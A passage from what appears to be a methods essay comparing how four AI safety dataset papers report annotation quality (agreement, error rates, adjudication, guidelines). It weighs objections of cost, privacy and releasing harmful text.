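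| Initial agreement | One kappa per dataset, stage unclear | Two kappas from before discussion, not by label | No | Only against final labels, on 50 unsafe records |
| Interval for agreement | No | No | No | No |
| Label frequencies | Yes | Yes, for all 16 labels | Safe and unsafe; categories only for items with one | Yes, for safe and unsafe |
| Items removed | Rule, no count | Yes | None after the models voted, judging by the totals | Filters, no count |
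| Adjudication | Rule, no count | Rule, no count | Number of items, not how people settled their own splits | Rule and number of labels changed |
| Error rate from a blind random sample | No | No | No | No |
| Guideline | Summary and examples | Final definitions in full | Category names | Definitions and rules |

None of the four papers gives an uncertainty interval for agreement or an error rate from a blind random sample of the whole dataset, the two figures that would help most in correcting a classifier's score. The papers are better at reporting where the text came from and how often each label occurs, both of which a team can find out without extra labelling.

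Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. If Li and colleagues published the three experts' original labels for ReasoningShield, readers could tell what the kappa of 0.75 measures and how many gold labels came from a split vote. For *HarmThoughts*, publishing the 691 sentences with every annotator's label would let readers calculate agreement separately for each label, but measuring the error rate of Claude's labels would require new work.

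GuardZoo is the most surprising case because Mo and colleagues describe strict checks. Besides the daily spot checks, they reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent back any batch with a high error rate. These checks must have produced error rates, at least informally, but the paper includes none and instead states that the process "guarantees" highly reliable labels. A table of the daily results would be better evidence, at least for the labels that people assigned.

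GuardZoo's category counts are also incomplete. The paper lists how often each of 15 kinds of harm occurs among the 10,647 unsafe conversations with a single category, but not among the 5,776 with several. Only 70 conversations have child abuse as their sole category, but many more may combine it with another harm. Readers need the full count to judge whether a test on that category is meaningful.

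Li, Luo and colleagues report the most about corrections. They give the number of ATBench labels that changed, the kinds of label affected and the direction of the changes. They also say that their review was meant to correct labels and did not measure agreement. Readers of the other three papers have to compare the method with the claims to work out what is missing.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. At seven minutes per trace, one blind reading of 300 traces takes 35 hours. At the $17.78 an hour that the WildGuard team paid, that is about $620, or $1,240 for two independent readings. Experts would charge several times as much. The check would cost far more than the labelling for a dataset like *HarmThoughts*, whose model labels cost $22.38.

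That comparison is a fair argument against demanding a large audit from every small team, but most of the items on the list cost almost nothing to report. Teams already have the label counts, disagreements, removed items and guideline in their files, and He and colleagues produced their most informative table just by counting pairs of labels. A team with little money can check 100 traces instead of 300. If it found errors in 8%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points instead of three, still small enough to distinguish a dataset with a few errors from one with many. The expense also looks small compared with the cost of collecting human data. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for their dataset and that the total cost was at least ten times that.

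Candid reporting can put a team at a disadvantage. A paper that gives 67% agreement on one of its labels may look worse to a reviewer than one that reports a single unexplained kappa of 0.75. Conferences could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring every dataset paper to report the same figures, and reviewers could treat a missing figure as a weakness.

Privacy is a stronger objection for small teams. A file with one row per judgment shows how each annotator labelled every item, including texts about politics, religion and sex. In a large pool, replacing names with arbitrary codes gives reasonable protection. Ganguli and colleagues gave each crowdworker a number, warned them in advance that transcripts might be published without names, and collected demographic details anonymously from 115 of them. As a result, nobody could test whether people's backgrounds affected their attacks.

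Replacing names with codes doesn't protect annotators' identities in a team of three if the paper describes each member. ReasoningShield, for example, describes its senior expert as having over 20 papers at top venues. Colleagues could probably identify that person, and might then work out which code was theirs. Such a team can publish the descriptions or the individual labels, but shouldn't link them. If the unlinked labels still seem risky, a table of how often the experts chose each combination of labels would let readers calculate kappa.

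The last objection is that transparency about labels means publishing harmful text. Before releasing their data, Ganguli and colleagues considered the risks that someone would train a harmful model on it, that readers would come across upsetting material, and that the conversations would expose weaknesses in deployed systems. They decided that the benefits to research were greater, and removed every conversation that a filter for personal information had flagged. Li and colleagues were more restrictive with ReasoningShield, requiring applicants to explain what they want the data for and agree not to use it for harmful applications.

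A team can report everything on the list without publishing unsafe sentences, however. Counts, intervals, error rates and annotator codes reveal nothing about how to cause harm, and a team can identify items by number. Guidelines are a partial exception because annotators need realistic examples, but the *HarmThoughts* paper gives full definitions while redacting the operational details of its examples.

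Withholding the text prevents outsiders from relabeling it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the label records openly and give the traces to researchers who apply. This works only if everyone who reuses the data keeps the same restrictions. *HarmThoughts* describes its dataset as publicly available, although its traces come from ReasoningShield. A team that restricts access should therefore also set terms for derived datasets.
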